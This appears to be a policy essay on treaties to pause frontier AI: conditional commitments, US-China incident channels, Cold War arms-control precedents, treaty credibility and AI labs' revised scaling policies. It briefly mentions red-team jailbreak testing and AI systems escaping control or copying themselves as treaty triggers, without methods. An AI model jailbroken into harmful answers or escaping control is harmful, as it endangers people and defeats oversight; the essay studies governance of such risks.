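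Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, comes closest to the real question, but nobody has a settled test for it. Finke describes a system that outside testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. Each tried to get harmful answers to the same ten requests, and none succeeded with all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded with all ten within five days. If passing the first trial had been the condition for lifting a pause, the parties would have lifted it because of a result that soon failed to hold.

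Finke therefore recommends a two-stage agreement like the one described earlier. States would limit AI for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the limits for two more years or let the limits end.

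This plan would work better inside a conditional commitment than Finke's scenario suggests, provided that the five years begin at activation. If they began at entry into force, the treaty might expire before its trigger occurred. The organisation, however, should start work as soon as the treaty enters into force. It could then use the years before activation to decide how a pause should end, and might have an answer ready when the pause began.

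Finke arrived at the four months' notice in the sample clause by imagining that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the treaty's training limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the parties would have just enough warning to leave and stay ahead. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less. The MIRI draft requires twelve months.

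A four-month notice period is short enough to reassure a nervous government, but it also weakens the pause, since any party could be training again that soon after giving notice. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up. Past experience supports that caution. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and governments still disagree about whether North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid.

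### What governments can leave to experts

Barten's treaty seems not to specify how close to losing control is too close, though everything depends on the answer. He admits that the question is difficult, but says that someone will have to answer it and that the safety institutes are in the best position to do so. The institutes know how to test models and are public bodies independent of the companies, which is a reason to prefer them to other candidates but does not show that they can do the job. Scholefield and colleagues themselves call evaluation an immature science, in which rewording a test can significantly change the result. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

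Legislators often delegate technical decisions. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets officials revise its compute threshold. But the power to stop a country's leading AI project is much greater, and governments may be less willing to delegate it.

Governments could instead decide before they sign how much danger to tolerate, which is a political question, and leave the factual questions to experts. Finke considers a council of experts that would forecast the likelihood of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might well reject its forecast as a basis for deciding, since one may care more about mass unemployment than about rogue AI, or be willing to take more risk than the experts are. Finke's alternative is to ask the council whether researchers have solved particular problems that the states have chosen in advance. The same method works for triggers,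 because experts can say whether an AI system has copied itself or passed a specified test.

Barten attempts this with a figure of 0.002 per cent a year, but the comparison with nuclear power does not establish that figure. Scholefield and colleagues cite an American goal of less than 0.01 per cent a year for damage to a reactor's core, which is five times as high. Engineers also have established methods for estimating the risk of a reactor accident, while nobody can yet estimate the risk from a frontier AI model with much confidence.

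Governments must also decide what happens when experts cannot tell whether a model is safe. Miotti and Wasil argue that developers should have to provide evidence of safety, as companies do in other dangerous industries. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes that governments will have to prove a model is dangerous. He suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help. The institutes could develop such tests while the treaty's pause is still dormant.

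Until the tests improve, the choice between these two rules will largely determine how often a pause applies. Strictly requiring proof of safety could stop almost every model above the threshold, while strictly requiring proof of danger might stop almost none. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty says that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that the model does. This leaves it unclear what should happen when they are unsure. Drafters could fix this with one sentence, but governments would have to agree on which rule to adopt.

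## The case for building agreements step by step

A step-by-step agreement begins with matters that governments may be able to agree on. Two governments may agree on whom to call after an accident, for example, even if they cannot agree on how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to stop. At first the agreement contains no limit on AI and no promise of one, so a sceptical government can join without settling the questions that make shelf-ready drafts and conditional commitments difficult.

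Supporters expect rivals to learn to trust procedures by using them, even if they never come to trust each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have built that habit by exchanging test messages every hour for decades, so in a crisis neither side has to wonder whether the line works.

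Small agreements also put in place staff and institutions that later agreements can use. Even a modest promise to report accidents requires a duty officer in each capital, a standard form and a common vocabulary, and a later treaty limiting training runs would need all of these. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), suggests starting with exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

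Mistakes do less harm in a small agreement, too. If the threshold for reporting accidents is too low, officials get too many reports and can raise it the following year. A threshold set too low in a treaty that stops training could shut down a country's leading AI project. The Moscow hotline also needed correcting. It originally ran on a telegraph cable, with a radio circuit as backup. A Finnish farmer once cut the cable with a plough, and in 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite links.

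### What the United States and China agreed in September 2026

On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The Americans kept their chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion at that week's trade talks as the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Officials from both governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI.

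Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days and produced two agreements. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the same dialogue and channel but called the technology AI.

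The difference in names may be harmless, but shared definitions are one of the main things small agreements ought to produce. The two governments have had this trouble before. After the leaders' summit in May, both announced a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026) compared their statements in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that the two governments meant different things by it.

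Neither part of the September deal restrains AI development. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the deal as a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to enter a conflict by accident. The deal has no means of verification or enforcement.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as planned. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19 and discussed AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026),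 reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, but does not mention the dialogue or the channel. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session or published any results.

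The most concrete news came on November 20, when Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If both governments stand by Bessent's description, the understanding has expanded in two years from nuclear weapons to all military decisions that use AI, which is how a step-by-step approach should work. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and nobody has explained how one country would check the other's command systems.

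As of mid-November, the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after receiving an alert. EconoTimes cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without a common understanding of these things one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Soviet–American hotline memorandum of June 1963 was far more specific, setting out the cable's route, the number of teleprinters at each end and the method of encryption.

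The same two governments have moved faster on trade. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, which held its first meeting on November 13, with a working group on agriculture to follow. Officials have less reason to hurry on an AI channel because, unlike lower tariffs, it gives them little to show voters or exporters until something goes wrong.

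It is also unclear whether Washington regards the deal as a first step. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Bessent was more open to expansion and said that the need for new areas of risk management would grow as the technology advanced. The two positions are compatible if the United States wants closer arrangements with China but no worldwide regulator. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), so the two governments may disagree about what a second step should be, even if both want one.

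### From the hotline to SALT

The usual precedent for starting small is the series of nuclear agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During the crisis, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took many hours to encode, deliver and translate. The two governments signed a memorandum to set up a hotline on June 20, 1963. On August 5, they and Britain signed the partial test ban, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, opened for signature on July 1, 1968. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969. In May 1972 they produced a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles and a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

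The dates do not support the idea that the hotline made the test ban possible, even though the order of the agreements suggests that each one led to the next. The hotline began operating on August 30, more than three weeks after the test ban was signed, so nobody could have learned to trust the Soviet Union by using it before signing. Diplomats had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and Kennedy announced the decisive round of talks ten days before the hotline memorandum. The missile crisis better explains both agreements, because it frightened the leaders into wanting a faster line of communication and an early success in arms control.

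The negotiators also succeeded because they dropped the hardest question. Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections each would allow to check for underground tests, so they left those tests out of the agreement. Each could detect other kinds of tests without entering the other's territory.

The test ban did more to prepare the way for the NPT. American and Soviet diplomats worked on both in the same disarmament committee in Geneva, and the preamble to the NPT refers to the 1963 treaty's aim of ending all nuclear tests. But the two powers also had a strong motive unrelated to the test ban. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and neither Washington nor Moscow wanted West Germany to be next. The NPT was also easier for both to accept because it mainly restricted other countries.

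The link between the NPT and SALT is the best evidence that one agreement helped cause another. States without nuclear weapons wanted something in return for forgoing them, and Article VI of the NPT commits the parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race. On the day the treaty opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would hold talks on strategic arms. But the NPT was only part of the cause. The Soviet Union was catching up with the American missile force, both countries faced the expense of missile defences, and satellites now let each count the other's launchers without inspectors. The talks were also easy to disrupt. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks after Johnson's announcement, and negotiations did not start for another fifteen months.

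Large negotiations sometimes produced small agreements. In September 1971, while SALT was under way, its negotiators' work led to two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. One improved the hotline. The other required each country to notify the other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The two countries agreed to this duty eight years after they agreed to set up the hotline. An AI incident channel resembles the notification agreement more than the original hotline, because it depends on officials choosing to report bad news about their own side.

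The Cold War record therefore supports a limited version of the step-by-step argument. Early agreements gave later negotiators a forum, experienced diplomats and, in Article VI, a promise that other countries could hold them to. Later agreements also depended on fear, a military balance and satellites, which the early agreements did not supply. Even with the forum, reductions came slowly. The 1972 freeze covered launchers but not warheads, and both countries added thousands of warheads in the following years. They did not agree to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles until 1987, 24 years after the hotline, and frontier AI changes much faster than missiles did.

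A hotline is also useless if the other side does not answer. The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing declined. Practice makes a channel technically more reliable, but a government can still decide it is better off not answering.

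### The Manchester Compact and the Geneva talks

Britain has proposed a first step for a larger group of countries. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

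Disclosure and independent checks are the most promising parts, because a later agreement on limits would need both. A statement that humans should stay in control would be easier to get, but it would change little, since Xi already says this and few governments would say the opposite. The main obstacle is the United States. According to Stan, it has asked the G20 not to govern AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump again opposed global rules that could stifle the technology. G20 leaders normally issue declarations by consensus, so Burnham may have to choose between a text that Washington can sign and one that contains real duties.

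The talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva show how long such a process can last. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. Its members decided in 2013 to discuss weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. On November 21, 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

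Supporters of small steps can point out that the years of discussion produced something drafters can now build on. In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. The same convention can also produce law. In 1995 its members added a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had made much use of them.

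But blinding lasers mattered little to most armed forces, while several major powers regard autonomous weapons as important to future wars. That probably explains more of the delay than any lack of vocabulary. The members decide by consensus, so a few reluctant states could prolong the talks without openly rejecting a treaty. Governments that want to avoid limits on frontier AI could use a long series of dialogues in the same way.

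### The objection that shallow agreements prove little

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known case against reading too much into early success in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whose *On Compliance* (1993) argued that states generally keep their treaties and that most breaches come from unclear wording or lack of capacity. On that view, governments should respond to breaches more with clarification and help than with punishment.

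Downs and his co-authors accepted that compliance was high but doubted that it meant much. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States comply with shallow agreements because these require little that they would not have done anyway. As an agreement gets deeper, each party has more to gain by cheating, so the others need a larger penalty to deter it. A record of high compliance with shallow agreements therefore does not show that states would comply with a deep one that lacked enforcement.

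To apply this to AI with invented numbers, suppose that hiding an embarrassing accident is worth 1 unit to a government, and that the incident channel, which it would lose if caught, is worth 5. If the government is likely to be caught, it will report the accident. Now suppose the two countries agree to pause large training runs, and a secret run would be worth 100. Losing the channel would no longer deter the government from cheating, even if it had reported every accident for ten years.

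Defenders of small steps can accept all of this, because they have a better argument than the claim that reporting accidents makes a government more honest about training runs. Early agreements can build the means of detecting and punishing cheating that a deeper agreement will need. They can also change what governments want, by giving them better information about the danger or by creating companies and officials with an interest in the new rules.

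The agreements on the ozone layer are the best example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little beyond research and the exchange of information. Two years later the Montreal Protocol committed its parties to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. Enforcement grew along with the commitments, since the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Scientists had meanwhile discovered the ozone hole, and chemical companies were developing substitutes, so the early convention alone does not explain the stronger commitments. In *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000), Downs, Kyle Danish and Barsoom argued that experience gave little support to the wider hope that lenient agreements tend to deepen.

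The partial test ban shows that a shallow agreement can make a deeper one harder to reach. Public anger in the early 1960s was largely about radioactive fallout. Once tests moved underground, much of the fallout stopped, and so did much of the pressure on governments. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before. States did not conclude a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it is still not in force. Leaders who have announced an AI dialogue could likewise tell worried voters that they have dealt with the problem.

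The objection is therefore strongest against agreements that involve only talk. Exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits would do almost nothing to help the parties check whether a limit was being followed. Sharing methods for testing models, as Bessent proposed, would be more useful, because the same tests could later help decide when a limit should apply. Advance notice of large training runs, as in the invented step-by-step clause given earlier, would be better still if each side could compare the notices with what it knew about the other's chips and data centres. Governments would then find out how much cheating they could detect while the stakes were still low.

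## Whether states would keep a promise once its condition is met

Governments' ability to detect cheating matters most for conditional commitments, because a capability trigger occurs just when a country has the most to gain from breaking its promise. Suppose the trigger is an AI system that can do most AI research by itself. While no such system exists, a government gives up little by promising to stop at that point. Once a country's leading company has built one, stopping could mean giving up faster science, better weapons and perhaps a lasting lead over every rival. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a government sincerely prefers one plan today and a different one when the time comes to carry it out. Other governments can foresee the change, so they may disbelieve even a sincere promise.

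States are less likely to break a promise triggered by an incident, because an accident frightens the government that promised to stop. Governments that sign a shelf-ready draft after a shock know what they are giving up when they sign, but they too must keep the promise after the fear has faded.

### When keeping the promise pays

In a simple model, a state keeps its promise if:

> chance of detection × loss if caught ≥ gain from breaking the promise

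Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would gain 10 by breaking its promise and lose 15 if caught. At a 50 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss is 7.5, which is less than the gain, so the state breaks the promise. At 80 per cent, the expected loss is 12, so the state keeps the promise. The break-even chance of detection is 10 divided by 15, or about 67 per cent.

Suppose also that 9 of the 15 comes from losing the rival's restraint, since the rival would resume training too, and that sanctions and a damaged reputation account for the other 6. The break-even point then depends heavily on the circumstances:

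| Situation | Gain | Loss if caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty is new and the capability is remote | 2 | 15 | 13% |
| The trigger occurs | 10 | 15 | 67% |
| The capability has become twice as valuable | 20 | 15 | No level is enough |
| The trigger occurs, but the state believes its rival is already cheating | 10 | 6 | No level is enough |
| The trigger occurs, and the state fears the new system | 4 | 15 | 27% |

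The first two rows show time inconsistency. Inspections that are good enough when governments sign may be far too weak when the trigger occurs. The fourth row shows why inspections must also reassure honest states. A state that thinks its rival is already cheating doesn't expect its own cheating to end the rival's restraint, so it may cheat even if it is certain to be caught.

The last row gives the best reason for optimism. It assumes a 10 per cent chance that the new system would cause a disaster in which the state would lose 60, which reduces the expected gain by 6. An AI system that escapes control endangers the country that built it, so a government that fears this needs less policing. A government that doubts the danger still needs the full 67 per cent, and its companies would have good reason to encourage that doubt.

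The model does not account for when cheating is caught. If six months of secret training gave a country a decisive lead, discovering the training in the seventh month would be too late to deter it.

### What a signature adds

A signature can help by giving a state more to lose from a breach. As Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can show they are serious. They can tie their hands by creating "audience costs", which they suffer only if they fail to follow through, chiefly because people at home punish them. Or they can sink costs by spending money beforehand, for instance on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either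 signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this also raises the risk of war.

A public, ratified treaty gives a leader more to lose at home by breaking a promise. If that extra loss is 3, the total loss in the invented example rises to 18 and the break-even point falls from 67 to 56 per cent. Money already spent on inspectors shows that a government was serious at the time, but it does not reduce the later temptation to break the promise, because the money is gone either way. The spending helps mainly if the inspectors get better at catching cheats.

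Fearon was writing about leaders who threaten to fight and then back down, which tends to make them look weak, but a leader who broke an AI pause could look strong. An American president who resumed AI training "to stay ahead of China" might win votes, and China's leaders do not face competitive elections. The audience cost of breaking an AI treaty could therefore be close to zero unless the public shares the fear that motivated it.

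Withdrawal clauses make it even easier to abandon a promise, because a state can leave lawfully instead of cheating. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied these clauses in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), which Finke cites when discussing the right to withdraw as an incentive to join. A government persuaded to sign a conditional commitment by the right to leave is most tempted to use that right just after the condition is met.

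The length of a notice period matters, but so does what a state may do during it. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, and its designers spent those two years working on battleships far above the treaty's limits. A notice period can also last longer than the government that gave notice. The United States' first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on November 4, 2020, the day after voters chose a president who rejoined within months.

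The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons deals with time inconsistency more directly. A state must give twelve months' notice to withdraw, and if it is in an armed conflict when the notice expires, it remains bound until the conflict ends. An AI treaty could similarly suspend the right to withdraw while a pause was active. But no state with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty, and governments with frontier AI companies might be just as reluctant to give up that right.

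### The plea that circumstances have changed

A state that wants to leave and has no convenient clause may invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. It allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if all of these are true:

- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
- The change radically transforms what they still have to do.

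A state also cannot rely on a change that it brought about by breaking the treaty.

A capability trigger largely defeats the plea that circumstances have fundamentally changed, because parties that wrote the capability into the treaty can hardly claim not to have foreseen it. In 1997 the International Court of Justice also held that the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases, when it rejected Hungary's attempt to leave a treaty on building dams on the Danube. Hungary had pointed to the fall of communism, the project's falling profitability and new environmental knowledge.

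Finke thinks the most likely valid case in an AI agreement would be a country outside it gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But if the negotiators had discussed that possibility, it would be hard to call it unforeseen, so they would do better to write a specific rule for it.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a bad excuse for leaving a treaty harder to defend, but it cannot stop a state from using one. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, though it treats much of it as customary law. In practice, each government would judge the other's excuse for itself and decide whether to resume AI training.

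### Sanctions on Italy and larger battleships

In Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant, members made a clear conditional commitment to cut off all trade and financial relations "immediately" with any member that went to war in breach of its obligations.

Italy invaded Ethiopia on October 3, 1935. Within four days the League's Council had found Italy in breach, and about fifty governments soon agreed. Sanctions began on November 18. Members stopped lending to Italy, selling it arms and buying its goods, and banned some exports to it, such as rubber and tin. But they kept selling it oil, which its army needed most, and Britain and France left the Suez Canal open to its troopships. In December the British and French foreign ministers privately agreed on a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. Italian troops took Ethiopia's capital in May 1936, and members lifted the sanctions in July.

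The trigger's wording was clear enough and the League quickly found that its condition had been met, but most members carried out only the part of the promise whose consequences they could accept. Britain and France feared a war with Italy and wanted its help against Germany. They could also argue that American companies would replace any oil that members withheld, since the United States was outside the League. An AI pause could fail in the same way if governments announced that they had stopped but exempted military projects or training runs already under way.

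The Second London Naval Treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in March 1936, limited battleship guns to 14 inches. The limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States fitted 16-inch guns to its next battleships. Britain kept to 14 inches because redesigning its ships would have delayed them.

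Under another article, often called the escalator clause, parties could exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did so. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building larger ships, and Japan declined to answer. By the end of March all three had invoked the clause, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. They had no proof that Japan was building larger ships, but it had already begun the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons.

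Members of the League imposed only part of the penalty even though they had proof of a breach, while the naval powers released themselves in full on a suspicion. Incentives explain much of the difference. A state benefits from using a clause that lifts a limit, and it can do so alone. A penalty works only if other states join in, so each has a reason to wait for the rest.

Two cases cannot settle the question, but alliances provide a larger sample of conditional promises that are burdensome to keep. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) examined wars from 1816 to 1944 and found that states honoured their alliance commitments about three quarters of the time when the terms applied. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) used newer data and found that states did so 66 per cent of the time before 1945 and 22 per cent from then until 2003. Both studies' figures probably understate how reliable alliances are,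 because aggressors tend to attack countries whose allies they expect to stay out of the war.

States also leave many release clauses unused. According to Finke, no party has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, and only North Korea has used the exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Release clauses seem dangerous mainly when a party already wants to escape the limit, as the leader in an AI race probably would. Drafters should therefore require stronger evidence for lifting an AI pause than the naval powers required for building bigger ships.

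### How AI companies revised their promises

AI companies have made capability-triggered promises and then reached some of the triggers, so their record is the closest available test.

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. It kept this promise when the burden was moderate. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, even though it was not certain they had crossed the threshold.

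The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the terms changed along the way. In October 2024 the company replaced fixed tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from danger. It also turned the threshold for an AI system's ability to replicate itself into a checkpoint that would trigger more tests but not automatically stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below. In May, the month it activated the stricter safeguards, it narrowed their security standard so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for each change, some of them persuasive, but most of the changes made the policy easier to satisfy.

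Anthropic made its largest revision in February 2026, when it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, that politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards by itself. It made the change before reaching the higher levels, which in treaty terms means it renegotiated the promise before its condition could be met.

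Some of Anthropic's commitments now depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make a strong safety case, it will match them, and delay if necessary. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

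The July version narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would not count it as met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. In November the company determined that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had never described the original promise as depending on other companies. The company's best defence is that pausing alone might have handed the lead to less careful developers, but it could have written a condition about other developers into the policy in 2023.

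OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, changed less abruptly. Under the first version, from December 2023, the company could keep developing a model only if safeguards held its risk below the top level, "Critical". The April 2025 version, described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development once a model reaches Critical capability, and company leaders make the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified those safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system.

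The test came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its coming Astra model. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. After this and the Hugging Face incident, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). New monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by roughly 20 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical and released it two days later with stronger protections.

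This restraint was real and expensive, but it was brief, and the company decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework again, but appears not to have published a new version by early December. By then it was asking for shared rules, arguing that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

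Both companies accepted moderate burdens and kept control over the larger ones, much as the League's members did. States would probably be tempted to do the same, and they would have more at stake, since falling behind could threaten security as well as profits. States are also harder to punish than companies, which have to obey courts and can lose staff and customers.

Anthropic's board can approve a new policy without asking its competitors, but a state needs the other parties' consent to amend its treaty obligations, unless the text allows otherwise. Anthropic also objected mainly to stopping alone, and a treaty would require its rivals to stop too. The companies' record is therefore strong evidence against relying on unilateral promises but weaker evidence against relying on mutual ones. It also suggests that governments that dislike an approaching trigger will try to redefine it before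 they openly break the treaty.

### Making the promise harder to break

An automatic penalty raises the expected loss. If the loss in the invented example rose from 15 to 25, even a 50 per cent chance of detection would be enough, because the expected loss of 12.5 would exceed the gain of 10. But a penalty is itself a conditional promise, and the governments that must impose it may back down. Euro-area countries agreed in the 1990s to fine members that ran excessive deficits. Ministers suspended the procedure when France and Germany broke the rules in 2003, and set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero in 2016.

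Penalties are more believable when they take effect unless someone acts to stop them, as with the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran. The United States could license exports of AI chips to China for three months at a time, and China could do the same with the rare earths it refines. If either country broke the pause, the other could let the licences lapse. Each government would still have to resist its own exporters, who would lose sales.

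A law passed in advance applies to the state's own companies. Congress could provide that every licence for a large training run expires when the treaty's panel finds that the condition has been met. A president who wanted the runs to continue would then have to ask Congress for a new law, and companies could plan for the pause.

An American law on nuclear tests shows the strength and weakness of this method. A 1994 provision required the president to impose sanctions on any country without recognised nuclear status that tested a bomb. When India tested in May 1998, President Clinton imposed them within two days, and he also imposed them on Pakistan after its tests later that month. In July, Congress exempted credit for food exports, in time for American farmers to bid on a sale of wheat to Pakistan, and in October it let the president waive most of the other sanctions. The law made the first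 response almost certain, but the full sanctions lasted only about two months. For an AI pause, two months might be enough for inspectors to start work. An American law of this kind would reassure Beijing more than a Chinese one would reassure Washington, because the Chinese Communist Party controls China's legislature and courts.

Joint control of hardware reduces the gain from cheating. Finke describes proposals in which each party holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt their development by withholding it. For example, large training clusters might stop unless every party authorised them again each week. A government would then no longer have to trust its rival's intentions once the condition was met.

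This would be the strongest remedy if it worked, but it is the least ready, and Finke assumes in the recommendations that states do not have it. It would also let each country shut down the other's data centres during an unrelated dispute, so the parties would have to confine the keys to clusters used for frontier training. The system would not cover secret chips. The machines would still be on the host country's soil, so it could try to remove the locks. If that took its engineers several months and inspectors noticed on the first day, the other parties would at least have time to respond before the new training run was finished.

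## Which governments would sign, and when

Safeguards like these make a promise more credible, but they also make governments more reluctant to sign, because a government that expects to be held to its word looks closely at what it could lose. It will object less while it does not know whether it will be the one to lose.

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan described a "veil of uncertainty" in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). The more general a rule is and the longer it will last, the harder it is for people to predict how it will affect them, so they have reason to choose a rule they could accept in any position. Oran Young applied the idea to international negotiations in 1989.

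Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause in frontier AI is worth 5 to every party because it reduces a shared danger. It costs the leading country 10, since that country gives up its advantage, and it gives a country that is behind an extra 2, because its rival stops pulling away. A state with probability p of leading when the pause begins expects:

> 5 − 10p + 2(1 − p) = 7 − 12p

| Chance of leading | Expected value of signing |
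|---|---|
| 20% | +4.6 |
| 50% | +1 |
| 58% | about 0 |
| 80% | −2.6 |
| 100% | −5 |

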